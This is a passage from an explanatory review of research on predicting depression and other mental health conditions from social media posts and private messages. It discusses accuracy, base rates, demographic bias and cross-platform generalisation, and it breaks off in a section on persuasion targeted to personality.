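Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, avoided the platform problem by collecting tweets and questionnaires from the same 1,006 people. The participants, mostly in Britain and the United States, filled in nine questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health, and let the researchers link their answers to a year of Twitter activity. The researchers counted how often each person used words from various categories, trained a model on 70% of the group to predict depression scores, and tested it on the remaining 30%.

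The correlation between predicted and reported depression was 0.16, so the model explained 2.5% of the variation between people. Age and gender alone explained 3.9%, and adding a year of tweets raised this to only 4.5%.

The model was not specific to depression either. It predicted social anxiety equally well (r = 0.16) and did slightly better on generalised anxiety (0.21) and schizotypy (0.19), a tendency to unusual beliefs and perceptions. It failed only on alcohol abuse and impulsivity. Kelley and colleagues attribute this lack of specificity to the fact that people with one condition often have another. A score labelled "depression" might be better described as a weak sign of general distress, which would not help a clinician choose between treatments.

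People with higher depression scores tweeted more at night, for example, but so did people who scored high on apathy, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, schizotypy and impulsivity. The link was strongest for impulsivity.

Kelley and colleagues also measured how much a circular label can inflate a result. They labelled the same people as depressed or not in two ways, by whether they had used depression-related keywords in their tweets and by whether they had passed the questionnaire's cut-off. The AUC was 0.83 with the keyword labels and 0.56 with the questionnaire labels. Only half of the people who used the keywords met the cut-off. This comparison is cleaner than the schizophrenia test because the people, the site and the type of classifier stayed the same.

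The method may partly explain the weak results. Counting word categories is crude, most participants didn't tweet much, and a questionnaire about the present is a poor match for a year of posts. Among the quarter of users with the most tweets, the model explained 4.3% of the variation, which is better but still small. *Head versus heart* reports a correlation of 0.31 between depression scores and a neural network's predictions from Facebook posts. Age and gender alone gave 0.25, and combining them with the posts gave 0.32. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* cites a correlation of 0.39 for Facebook posts, which is about 15% of the variation. It also describes stronger results from asking people about their mood and analysing the answers they give in their own words.

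Kelley and colleagues note that psychiatry has few strong predictors of any kind. Adverse childhood experiences, a well-established risk factor, predict mental health problems at 18 with an AUC of only 0.58. A weak signal can still be useful for studying groups or in combination with other information, but they object to using it to judge one person.

### Facebook posts and medical records

The best evidence in favour of these tools comes from an emergency department in an American city. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) asked patients there to share their medical records and Facebook history. They found 114 people with a diagnosis code for depression and enough posts from before the code first appeared. For each of them, they selected five patients without the code, giving a sample of 683 in which one person in six had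 a depression diagnosis. The classifier used only posts written before the first recorded diagnosis.

The model's AUC was 0.69, against 0.57 for demographic information. In a smaller group with posts spread over several years, posts from the six months just before the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72, and accuracy fell as the posts got older. Using only posts from at least three months before the diagnosis still gave 0.62. The diagnosis, unlike a forum label, did not come from the posts, so the result avoids the circularity that Kelley and colleagues measured.

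Eichstaedt and colleagues also argue that the classifier did about as well as ordinary screening questionnaires. They took the questionnaires' figures from an earlier study of 1,551 older adults, which had compared answers with diagnoses in insurance claims. Doctors miss many cases of depression, so when a questionnaire picks up somebody whose depression no doctor recorded, this method counts it as an error. Matching medical records about as well as a questionnaire does therefore doesn't show that the classifier finds depression about as well. The two groups were also far apart in age, with the Facebook sample averaging 30.

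Other features of the design probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers excluded from the comparison group 40 people with related diagnoses, such as bipolar disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder, and 36 who took antidepressants but had no depression code. A clinic can't exclude these people, and Kelley and colleagues' results suggest they would be the hardest for a classifier to distinguish from depressed patients.

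The diagnosis codes are also imperfect, since some may record a patient's own account of past depression without any assessment. Frequent hospital patients also have more chances to receive a code, and the topic most strongly associated with a later diagnosis contained words such as "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". Eichstaedt and colleagues interpret this as a sign that depressed people visit emergency departments more, but the classifier may partly be predicting who sees doctors often.

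Screening based on posts also reaches only some patients. The researchers approached 11,224 patients, of whom 2,903 agreed to share their data, and could retrieve Facebook data for 1,175. Of the 176 people in that last group who had a depression code, 49 had written nothing on Facebook before the code appeared, so a tool that reads Facebook posts could not have flagged them earlier.

Other hospital-based studies found similar results. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* covers 999 consenting patients and 21 groups of illnesses. Facebook language improved on demographic predictions for 18 of the groups, including depression, anxiety, psychoses and diabetes. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* used Facebook data from people with clinically confirmed diagnoses, and could separate patients with schizophrenia-type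 disorders and mood disorders from healthy volunteers more than a year before the patients first went into hospital. This is easier than the task a doctor faces, because most people who come to a psychiatric clinic have something wrong and the doctor has to work out what.

Together with the Twitter study, these results suggest that posts contain some information about mental health, and that Facebook posts probably contain more than Twitter posts. None of the studies that used independent labels and tested many people came close to the 0.95 obtained with followers of a support account.

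### Private messages

Private messages are richer evidence than public posts because they include replies from friends, the order of events and things people wouldn't say in public. Ding and colleagues used 2.41 million private messages donated by 80 adolescents. A typical archive covered two years and 48 contacts. For each questionnaire, they gave the ten models only the messages from the 30 days it covered. The models ran on secure computers so no messages left the research environment.

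The predictions tracked visible events better than how supported the teenagers felt, but a common measure of accuracy did not show this. On the questionnaire about comparing oneself with others, one method's predicted totals were 83% "close" to the real ones, where 100% is an exact match. Yet those predictions had a correlation of -0.14 with the teenagers' own scores and varied less than half as much. If most people score near the middle of a scale, a model that gives everyone a middling score will look accurate but will not identify anyone who is struggling.

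Ding and colleagues also read 204 of the explanations the models generated with their scores. In one, a model listed friends' comforting replies and offers of help and gave a social support score of 3.8 to a participant who had reported 0. In another, a model dismissed several supportive exchanges, partly because they looked casual, and predicted 0 for someone who had reported 3.2. In a third, a model found no message that blamed social media for anxiety or lost time, and gave a score of 0 for problematic use when the real score was 3.33. Each explanation sounded reasonable, and a clinician reading it alone would have had no reason to doubt it.

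Improving how the models searched for relevant messages helped with visible events, raising the share of exactly correct answers on hostile treatment by peers from 62% to 75%. Overall scores for social support got slightly worse. Ding and colleagues argue that stronger models won't remove this limit, because a message can show that a friend offered help but not how the help felt. That seems right, although a stronger model might find indirect signs that these ones missed. The ten models tested were open ones that a university could run itself, and they saw no photographs or videos.

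Treating an unmentioned symptom as absent is a common error. Manduru and Domeniconi (2026), in *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, work on a task in which software reads someone's Reddit history and fills in a 21-question depression inventory for them. Earlier systems had to answer every question, so a person who never mentioned their appetite got the same answer as someone with no appetite problem. Manduru and Domeniconi's system looks for passages in which users describe their own state and leaves a question open if it finds none, so that a clinician could ask about it.

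Even then the software selects some odd passages. It selected "they get really violent" as evidence of agitation, when the writer worked at a clinic and was describing the children there. A further check is meant to reject such passages. But when it rejects every passage selected for a symptom, the system records that symptom as absent, which partly brings back the error the researchers set out to avoid.

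### What a flag is worth

The earlier calculation for 1,000 people showed how a low base rate leads to many false alarms. Even much better tools would have the same problem if clinics or platforms used them to screen the general population. Suppose a clinic screens the posts of 10,000 consenting people, 5% of whom (500) are depressed. The tool catches 75% of the depressed people (its recall, which doctors call sensitivity) and correctly clears 85% of everyone else (its specificity).

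It finds 375 of the 500 and misses 125. Of the 9,500 people who aren't depressed, it clears 8,075 and wrongly flags 1,425. Altogether it flags 1,800 people, of whom 375, or 21%, are depressed. The general formula for this share, the positive predictive value, is:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

A flag raises the chance that a person is depressed from 5% to 21%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 1.5%.

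The accuracy assumed for the tool is also generous. Kelley and colleagues' classifier, tested on all their participants, had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 79%. The best AUC from the emergency department, 0.72, corresponds to a sensitivity of about 42% at a specificity of 85%, if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The table applies these figures to the same 10,000 people.

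| Tool and outcome | People affected | Found | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed tool, depression | 500 | 375 | 1,425 | 21% |
| AUC of 0.72, as in Eichstaedt and colleagues, depression | 500 | about 208 | 1,425 | about 13% |
| Classifier from Kelley and colleagues, depression | 500 | 165 | 1,995 | 8% |
| Assumed tool, suicide attempt | 40 | 30 | 1,494 | 2% |

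The last row is for a rarer outcome, a suicide attempt within a year. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 people will make an attempt and the tool is as accurate as before. It would find 30 of them and raise 1,494 false alarms, so about one flag in 50 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the tool would have to correctly leave 99.7% of the people who will not make an attempt unflagged.

The tools that researchers have built for this purpose fall far short of that. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* pools 53 studies of suicide and hospital-treated self-harm. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%. The reviewers estimate that in populations where the outcome is rare, 0.1% of the people flagged would go on to have it. These tools don't read social media posts, so the figure doesn't directly measure the accuracy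 of tools that do, but a rare outcome lowers the share of correct flags whatever data a tool uses.

A tool's flags are correct much more often when the base rate is higher. *Machine learning strategies for predicting pediatric suicidal behaviors* describes a model for young patients in a Brazilian emergency setting. Its sensitivity of 71% and specificity of 76% were both lower than in the worked example, but 34% of its flags for suicide attempts were correct. Those figures imply that roughly 15% of the patients had attempted suicide. A mediocre tool can therefore be useful in a clinic whose patients are already at high risk, even though it would be close to useless on a whole platform.

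Eichstaedt and colleagues propose using posts as the first of several steps, and the arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose the 1,800 flagged people then fill in a questionnaire that catches 80% of depressed people and clears 90% of the others. That leaves about 443 people, of whom 300, or 68%, are depressed. Giving the questionnaire to all 10,000 would find 400 depressed people but also produce 950 false alarms. Reading posts first saves 8,200 questionnaires but misses 100 more depressed people, and the clinic has to read 10,000 people's posts. The calculation also assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but both might wrongly flag someone who is grieving, for example.

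### Using a flag in a clinic

The obvious misuse is to treat a flag as a diagnosis, and some researchers choose labels that make this easy. In *Depression subtype classification from social media posts*, AlSaad, Alshakhs and Thomas (2026) sorted nearly 15,000 tweets into "major", "bipolar", "psychotic", "postpartum" and "atypical" depression, or none. Their best model reached an F1 of 0.96. But a clinician has to rule out past episodes of mania before diagnosing major depression, and a single tweet doesn't contain enough information for that. The labels came from reading the tweets, and only 13% of the tweets were in the "no depression" group, so the score is little evidence of how well the model would work for screening. AlSaad and colleagues say that the categories are not psychiatric diagnoses, and suggest only non-diagnostic flags with a clinician involved. That caution may not reach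 a hospital manager who sees "psychotic depression, 99%" in a product brochure.

Reviews can encourage the same confidence. In *An in-depth exploration of machine learning methods for mental health state detection*, Hasan, Shifat and colleagues (2026) review 35 studies and describe machine learning as an effective and efficient way to detect mental health problems. One of the studies used microblog posts and film reviews. Hasan and colleagues do ask researchers to work more closely with mental health specialists.

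Excessive trust in a score is harder to document than a bad label. The schizophrenia, Twitter and emergency department studies tested only prediction, and none of the three teams gave its scores to clinicians to see how they would use them. Eichstaedt later described the hospital study, in Brookings' *How to responsibly predict depression diagnoses using social media*, as a test "in a real-life medical context". The patients and records were real, but the researchers were looking back at diagnoses that doctors had already made, and nobody received or missed treatment because of a score.

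There are still reasons to expect clinicians to trust these predictions too much. Ernala and colleagues ask how clinicians can judge a prediction when they can't see how the software reached it or what biases it has, and what they should do when it contradicts their own assessment. Language models add a fluent explanation to the score, which can hide the problem instead of solving it. A busy doctor who reads that Dana, the invented night-shift worker, is "at high risk of depression", with her night-time posts cited as evidence, might look for symptoms that fit that conclusion. Asking Dana why she is awake at three in the morning would quickly reveal that she works nights.

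False alarms burden patients and clinics even when a clinician catches them. If each of the 1,800 flagged people in the worked example had a half-hour interview, the clinic would spend 900 hours, or about six months of one person's full-time work, to find 375 cases. Kelley and colleagues warn that a high rate of false positives could overwhelm clinicians and interfere with care for others. When nobody catches the mistake, Ernala and colleagues expect harm to the patient's well-being, social life and work. They add that patients who discover that a doctor has been using such predictions without telling them may lose trust in the doctor.

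The harm from missed cases is harder to see. The 125 depressed people the tool missed are worse off only if someone relies on the result, for example if a doctor takes a low score as a reason not to ask about depression. People who write little about their feelings are the most likely to be missed, and they were a large part of the reason for early detection.

People whose posts are flagged also need follow-up. Kelley and colleagues point out that software developers, unlike clinicians, have no obligation to step in when their program finds a person in trouble, and they ask whether the burden would then fall on family, friends or the person concerned. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on screening, recommends depression screening for adults only where accurate diagnosis, treatment and follow-up are available. Most proposals for analysing posts include none of these.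 Gulino and Petrucci, for instance, recommend their Reddit system for cheap, large-scale monitoring, but Reddit users are pseudonymous and the forum has no clinic to refer them to.

Researchers who favour clinical use mostly accept these points and set conditions. In the university's announcement of the hospital study, carried by Medical Xpress, Eichstaedt, the best known of them, said the tool "raises yellow flags" and hoped it could one day send people directly to treatments that work at scale. His conditions in the Brookings article are patient consent, strict privacy rules, clear limits on who can see the data and why, and equal accuracy across races and genders. He wants clinics to use the software alongside questionnaires and clinicians. He fears uses such as involuntary confinement and an insurer refusing someone a life policy because of their posts.

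The study of Facebook data from before hospital admission compares such data to an X-ray or a blood test, as extra information for a clinician to weigh. This is a useful standard because doctors know roughly how often a blood test is wrong and in which patients, and laboratories check their equipment against known samples. Nobody has yet done equivalent checks for posts across ordinary clinics.

Ernala and colleagues also want the research to continue, but with patient data instead of proxies. They suggest data donation, partnerships with clinicians from the start, and an emergency protocol in place before anyone monitors patients' accounts in near real time. Proxies could still help researchers find people to invite into clinical studies. Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that people may change what they write once they know a doctor's software is reading it. The classifier would then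 be scoring posts less candid than those it was trained on, a problem better data won't fix.

Ding and colleagues suggest a smaller role for the software. It could report what it found, such as several late-night conversations in the past month, note what the messages can't establish, and prompt the person to say how they have been sleeping. The person's answer would count for more than the score.

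## Tests across ages, races and platforms

Eichstaedt and colleagues trained a classifier on Facebook posts from patients with an average age of about 30 and checked it against medical records. It might do much worse on posts by 70-year-olds, or on the same patients' posts on another site. Researchers test for such drops in accuracy by training a classifier on one group, dataset or platform and evaluating it on another.

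### Who posts, and where

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,511 US adults between January and June 2026 which platforms they ever use. Adults under 30 were several times as likely as those aged 65 and over to use X and Reddit, where researchers have collected much of their data.

| Platform | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (formerly Twitter) | 31% | 20% | 17% | 7% |
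| Reddit | 40% | 35% | 18% | 6% |
| Instagram | 79% | 64% | 41% | 21% |
| Facebook | 69% | 78% | 71% | 59% |

People who open a site only occasionally leave little to analyse, and fewer people use one daily. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that 18% of adults under 30 use X daily, compared with 4% of those aged 65 and over. The Pew survey quoted in beSpacific's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) found that no more than about one in five teenagers use Reddit or X, while about six in ten or more use TikTok and Instagram. A school that bought a classifier trained on Reddit posts would be applying it to an age group that the training data barely cover.

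People in Twitter datasets can be even younger than Twitter users overall. Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, studied 6.06 million Twitter users in 2,041 US counties, each with at least 30 posts. The median age in the average county was about 22 in their sample, compared with 39 in the census and about 29 for Twitter users in Pew's surveys. The researchers estimated ages from the words people used, so part of this gap may be error. People who post a lot may also be younger than people who mostly read.

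Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021) point out in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* that most mental health datasets have no demographic labels, so nobody can use them to check how well a new method works for each group.

A classifier trained on data from few older people has few examples to learn from of how they write when they are unwell. If the test data also include few older people, poor results for them will barely lower the overall accuracy. For example, if 3% of the people in a test are over 65, and the classifier is right about 50% of them and 80% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 79%.

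### Learning age instead of illness

A different error arises when the labelled group is younger than the comparison group. Suppose a developer compares 500 people who tweeted about a depression diagnosis (average age 21) with 500 random users (average age 35). Mentions of homework, exams and strict parents will help separate the two groups even if they have nothing to do with depression. The classifier gives these words weight and scores well in testing because the test users have the same age gap. In use, it would tend to flag healthy students and miss depressed 50-year-olds. Dana, the invented night-shift worker, would get a higher score partly for writing like a 23-year-old.

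Models can easily learn this shortcut because writing reveals age much more clearly than depression. Estimates from the age-guessing software that Giorgi and colleagues used had a correlation of 0.86 with people's reported ages, while the Facebook models described earlier reached 0.31 and 0.39 for depression scores. In the study with the 0.31 result, age and gender alone came fairly close to that figure, so much of the posts' predictive power may have come from revealing those two traits.

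Age matching keeps a classifier from using signs of age as a shortcut. For each person in the labelled group, the researcher chooses a comparison person of about the same age, and usually the same gender. The word "homework" then appears about equally often in both groups, so it no longer helps the classifier. CLPsych, one of the two Twitter datasets that Aguirre and colleagues examined, matches users who had declared a depression diagnosis with comparison users of closely similar age and gender. The users' ages were not recorded, so the matching relied on ages that software had inferred from the tweets, and any errors in those ages carried over.

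A comparison group matched to 21-year-olds contains nobody aged 70, so matching doesn't add older people to a study. It also excludes people who have no match. Matching removes age as a clue even where age is linked to risk. Removing it is right for testing what people's words reveal, but a clinic that knew its patients' ages would probably want to use them.

### Reweighting a young sample

A health department estimating how common depression is in a region can correct for a young sample by reweighting it. Suppose 70% of its sample is under 35, compared with 30% of the region's population. The classifier flags 20% of the under-35s as depressed and 8% of everyone else.

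Raw estimate: 0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 8% = 16.4%

Reweighted estimate: 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 8% = 11.6%

Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. People under 35 make up 30% of the population but 70% of the sample, so each has a weight of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. Each older person has a weight of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. The raw figure was higher than the weighted one because people under 35 had a higher flag rate and were overrepresented in the sample.

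Reweighting changes how much each person's result counts towards the total, but not the result itself. If the classifier wrongly flags Dana, or misses a depressed 60-year-old because its training data included few people of that age, reweighting doesn't correct either error.

These errors can also distort the population estimate. Suppose the classifier finds only half of the older people it should, so their true rate is 16%, not 8%. The true regional rate would then be 17.2%, which is closer to the raw estimate of 16.4% than to the reweighted 11.6%. Reweighting works only if the classifier is about equally good in each group. It also assumes that older people on the platform are similar to those who aren't.

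Giorgi and colleagues tested reweighting on real data, using tweets to predict four measures for each county: deaths from heart disease, deaths from suicide, life satisfaction, and the share of adults who rated their own health as fair or poor. Standard reweighting by age, gender, income and education did not improve the predictions and often made them worse.

Weighting can improve population estimates from a skewed sample, but the usual survey method isn't enough. One reason was that many groups within a county contained very few Twitter users, so a handful of accounts received very large weights. The software's guesses about age and income also varied less than the true values. The researchers then merged or smoothed the thin groups and spread out the guesses. This raised the share of variation between counties that the model explained by an average of 17.8% compared with no weighting,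 and by 53% for life satisfaction.

### Race and the language of depression

Aguirre and colleagues tested whether depression classifiers work equally well across gender and race. Their two Twitter datasets had 950 and 2,800 users, half of whom had declared a depression diagnosis. Neither dataset recorded race, so the researchers inferred it from the words in users' tweets. The software they used was right about 82% of the time, and they kept only the users with the highest-confidence predictions. White people and women were over-represented compared with the researchers' estimate of who on Twitter has depression. The smaller dataset's training set contained no Hispanic men.

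The classifiers generally did worse for people of colour, but whether women or men of colour had the lower scores depended on the dataset. In the smaller one, the F1 was 0.41 for women of colour and 0.76 for men of colour. In the larger one, it was 0.91 for women of colour and 0.45 for men of colour. This suggests that the results for small groups are unstable, especially as the researchers had to combine Asian, Black and Hispanic users into one category. The study is good evidence that accuracy varies between groups, but weaker evidence about which groups get less accurate results.

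The researchers then rebalanced the larger dataset in two ways. They matched its demographic mix to survey estimates of who has depression, and they gave every group the same number of people.

| Group | F1, all the data | F1, matched to a national survey | F1, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
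| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Aguirre and colleagues find the smaller gaps encouraging. Matching to the survey helped men of colour, but with equal groups most of the narrowing came from worse results for everyone else. Some of that loss probably occurred because balancing left less data. Error rates stayed higher for people of colour even when each group supplied the same number of people for training, so a shortage of examples did not fully explain the gap.

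For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited Facebook users through a survey company. Participants reported their own race, so the researchers didn't have to guess it. They also filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and shared their status updates. From more than 2,100 people, the researchers selected 868, half Black and half White, matched on age and gender. The average age was 38. The researchers trained one model on the White participants' posts and another on the Black participants' posts, then tested both on participants from each group who were held out of training.

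| Model trained on | Correlation with depression scores, White participants | Correlation with depression scores, Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The model trained on White participants explained about 15% of the variation in depression among White participants (a correlation of 0.39) and less than 2% among Black participants (0.13). Training on Black participants' posts didn't help. With 434 people in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 0.39 and 0.13, though it could explain the difference between correlations of 0.20 and 0.13. A second set of models, which used embeddings instead of word counts, showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.10 or less for Black participants.

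The verbal signs of depression also differed by race. White participants with higher depression scores used "I", "me" and "my" more often, as earlier research would predict. Black participants used these words more overall, but their use did not rise with depression. Language about self-criticism, worthlessness and feeling like an outsider was also linked to depression only among White participants. Aguirre and colleagues had found a similar result for first-person pronouns in some of their groups.

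Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black people, or may show in ways the study did not measure, such as other kinds of words, or tone and speed of speech. For pronouns, they suggest that European Americans more typically see themselves as independent, while Black Americans may combine this with a second sense of self. They did not test any of these explanations.

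Rai and colleagues report in their supplement that the two groups had written similar amounts, with medians of about 14,300 words for White and 12,600 for Black participants, so the amount of text is less likely to explain the gap. They also cite research showing that the PHQ-9 works similarly across racial groups, which makes it unlikely that the questionnaire caused the gap. But 434 people is a small training set for a model that considers thousands of words and topics, so a much larger sample of Black users might reveal signs that this one missed. The study covered only Black and White Americans on one platform.

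Differences in accuracy between groups matter for public health monitoring as well as for individual screening. Aguirre and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a classifier run on social media posts estimated that depression was more common among Black and Hispanic people than among White people. They consulted two national surveys, one of which found no difference between racial groups, while the other found more depression among White Americans. A health department that relied on the classifier could misdirect money.

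### Moving between datasets and platforms

Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, tested depression classifiers across several social media platforms. Accuracy fell substantially when a classifier trained on one platform was used on another. The researchers also found that other differences between people with and without depression in the data can make a classifier look better than it is.

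How well a classifier transfers between datasets from the same platform depends on how similar the datasets are. Trifan and Oliveira (2021) trained and tested classifiers across two public Reddit datasets of people who said they had depression, and concluded that this kind of transfer was still immature. The model in *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping* (Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) transferred much better, with an AUC of 0.96 on the Reddit dataset it was trained on and 0.94 on another dataset it had never seen.

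Karthiga and colleagues take the small drop in performance as confirmation that the model generalises. However, both datasets came from Reddit and took their labels from the forum where someone had posted, so a model that had learned only how people write in support forums would also pass this test. The researchers acknowledge that the model still needs testing on other platforms and on diagnosed patients.

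A larger recent test gave much worse results. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four models on 35,556 posts from a public collection, labelled as normal, depression, anxiety or stress. Every model had an AUC of at least 0.98 on other posts from that collection, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on Reddit comments and about 0.60 on tweets. The best Reddit result came from a model whose earlier training had included the same Reddit data. The share of depression cases the models recognised was about 80 percentage points lower on Reddit than in the original collection.

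Not all of this fall is due to the platform. The Reddit comments and tweets had no mental health labels, so Pall and Yadav converted existing emotion labels, counting sadness as depression, fear as anxiety and anger as stress. They also tried cruder groupings, such as normal against any condition, and the fall was about as large. They conclude that the conversion didn't cause the fall, but their check can't establish this because every grouping still treats a sad comment as a sign of illness. The texts also differed in length, averaging 118 words in the training collection, 14 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter. The training collection combined posts from several platforms, but the models' performance still fell on the Reddit comments and tweets.

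Pall and Yadav also compared two ways of adapting a model to a new platform, each using a few hundred labelled posts from it. Recalibration adjusts the scores so that, for example, predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. It cut the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy from 36 percentage points to 4. But it barely changes how the models rank the posts, so the AUC hardly changed. Training the models further on the same posts raised the AUC by 0.22 on average. Some of that gain probably came from learning the converted labels, and the researchers ran this experiment only once per model. Even so, it seems worth collecting a few hundred labelled posts from a new site before using a classifier there.

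Transfer can also work across languages if the developer adapts the model. *Cross-Domain Depression Detection via Harvesting Social Media* describes a system that used plentiful English data from Twitter to help detect depression on Weibo, where labelled data were scarce. Its F1 score was more than 3.4% better than the scores from existing transfer methods and from training on Weibo data alone. The labels on both platforms came from people's own declarations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the system would work on patients.

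### Changes over the years

A classifier can also become outdated on the platform where it was trained. CLPsych's tweets date from 2008 to 2013, and people write differently online now. *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (2022) cites a classifier that estimated a rise of more than 50% in depression among Reddit users after the Covid-19 pandemic began, though the results of other computational studies were inconsistent. Depression may well have increased, but words had also changed meaning. For example, a post about not leaving the house for two weeks might have been a sign of depression in 2019, but by April 2020 the writer might have been following lockdown rules.

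Labels can also go out of date. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that researchers apply one declared diagnosis to posts from periods of varying length, so posts someone wrote after recovering can still count as examples of how depressed people write.

A platform's users also change. Gottfried and Park report that 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used X in 2023, including people who lean towards each party. In 2025 the figures were 19% and 24%. Someone estimating political opinion from X with a classifier trained in 2023 would see a shift to the right even if no American's views had changed.

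### Twitter and English

Researchers chose Twitter largely because its data were easy to get. In *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, a review of 164 studies that predicted mental health from tweets, Di Cara (2023) explains that most posts were public and the company let researchers download them in bulk. Facebook and Instagram withdrew their research access first, and Twitter later changed its terms too. In Pew's 2026 survey, 59% of people aged 65 and over used Facebook and only 7% used X, so the loss of Facebook data probably made the shortage of older people in these studies worse.

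The 164 studies relied on only 119 usable datasets, since many teams reused existing ones. A skew in one popular dataset can therefore affect many papers that look independent. More than half of the studies predicted depression, while only 8% covered anxiety, although anxiety is common.

Jin and colleagues, who built a Chinese dataset, note that most of the available data are in English. They compared Weibo posts with an English Twitter dataset covering similar disorders and found that the platforms often differed more than the disorders did. A classifier moved from one to the other could easily respond to the platform or the language instead of the illness. The comparison can't separate these causes, because the Weibo users came from disorder communities, while the Twitter users came from a search for set phrases.

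Limiting a dataset to English can also exclude some English speakers. Giorgi and colleagues warn that language-filtering software makes mistakes on dialects such as African American English, so it may remove some of the Black users for whom depression classifiers already work poorly.

### What language models add

Language models don't need a training set of posts, but that doesn't solve the problem of skewed samples. A developer who writes a prompt has no comparison group to match by age and can't see which associations the model picked up from general text. The only way to find out whether the model works equally well for everyone is to test it on people from each group.

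Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, tested two models on transcripts of 189 interviews designed to support the diagnosis of distress, not on social media posts. One was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, and the other was an older kind of model trained on the interviews. The older model's recall was 71 percentage points lower for Hispanic than for White participants, and 25 points lower for Black participants. GPT-4o-mini did better overall, especially for Hispanic participants, and had a smaller gap between men and women. Racial gaps remained, and neither adding examples to the prompt nor telling the model to treat everyone fairly reliably reduced them.

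Only three Hispanic participants in the sample were depressed, so recognising one more or one fewer would change the recall by 33 percentage points. The better result for Hispanic participants could easily be due to chance.

Stating a person's race or gender can also change a language model's assessment. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) describes a test in which a small open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, judged from summaries of hospital stays whether patients were at risk of depression. When the prompt stated gender, the model rated women's risk 3.6% higher than men's on average, and when it stated race, it rated Black patients' risk 4.3% higher than White patients'.

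Some of that difference could reflect real rates, since surveys find depression almost twice as common in women as in men. It would still affect the scores of people whose posts give no other sign of illness. A model can often guess race and gender from a user's posts, so leaving them out of the prompt would not necessarily remove the effect.

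## Experiments on persuasion matched to psychological profiles

To persuade people with messages tailored to their posts, a sender needs psychological profiles that are more accurate than chance and tailored messages that work better than the best single message sent to everyone. Tailored messages can backfire if many of them reach people they weren't written for.

Persuasion based on social media posts depends on how well posts reveal people's traits and on whether messages matched to those traits are more persuasive. On the first question, validation studies mostly find that scores predicted from posts or Likes correlate with people's own questionnaire scores at roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Persuasion experiments usually test only the second. Researchers have participants fill in a personality questionnaire, or give their age and politics, and tailor messages to the answers. A campaign working from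 posts would know its targets less well. Few experiments tailor messages to people's online activity and then measure what they buy or believe.

### Three campaigns on Facebook

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) is a well-known study that profiled each person from a single Facebook Like instead of from posts. The researchers ran three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers choose an audience by personality, but it did let them choose people who liked particular pages. The researchers had a database that linked millions of users' Likes to their scores on a 100-question personality test, so they could calculate how extraverted a page's fans were on average. The ten Likes they chose to represent introverts included "Stargate" and "Computers", and the ten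 for extraverts included "Making People Laugh".

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for a week. The researchers wrote some ads for extraverts and some for introverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. The ads reached 3.13 million people and led to 390 purchases. Matching an ad to its audience made no difference to clicks, but the odds of a purchase were 1.54 times as high with a matched ad as with a mismatched one.

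The second campaign promoted a crossword app and matched ads to openness to experience, the trait that separates people who like novelty from people who prefer the familiar. It reached 84,176 people, of whom 500 installed the app. Matching raised the odds of a click by 38% and of an install by 31%.

In the third, a games company already targeted its bubble-shooting puzzle at people connected to similar games, who were introverted according to the database. The researchers tested the company's usual ad, "Intense action and brain-bending puzzles!", against a calmer one, "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The calmer ad raised the odds of a click by 30% and of an install by 15%. This campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the calmer ad may simply have been better regardless of personality. The researchers say their further analyses rule this out as the whole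 explanation.

The abstract reports "up to 50% more purchases", which sounds larger than the effect was. About 15 of every 100,000 people reached by matched beauty ads made a purchase, compared with about 10 of every 100,000 reached by mismatched ads. The comparison also favours targeting, since no advertiser would deliberately send people the wrong ad. The realistic alternative is to show everyone the ad that does best overall, and the published counts allow a rough comparison with that approach.

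| Campaign and audience | Buyers or installs per 100,000 people, matching ad | Buyers or installs per 100,000 people, mismatched ad |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty shop, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
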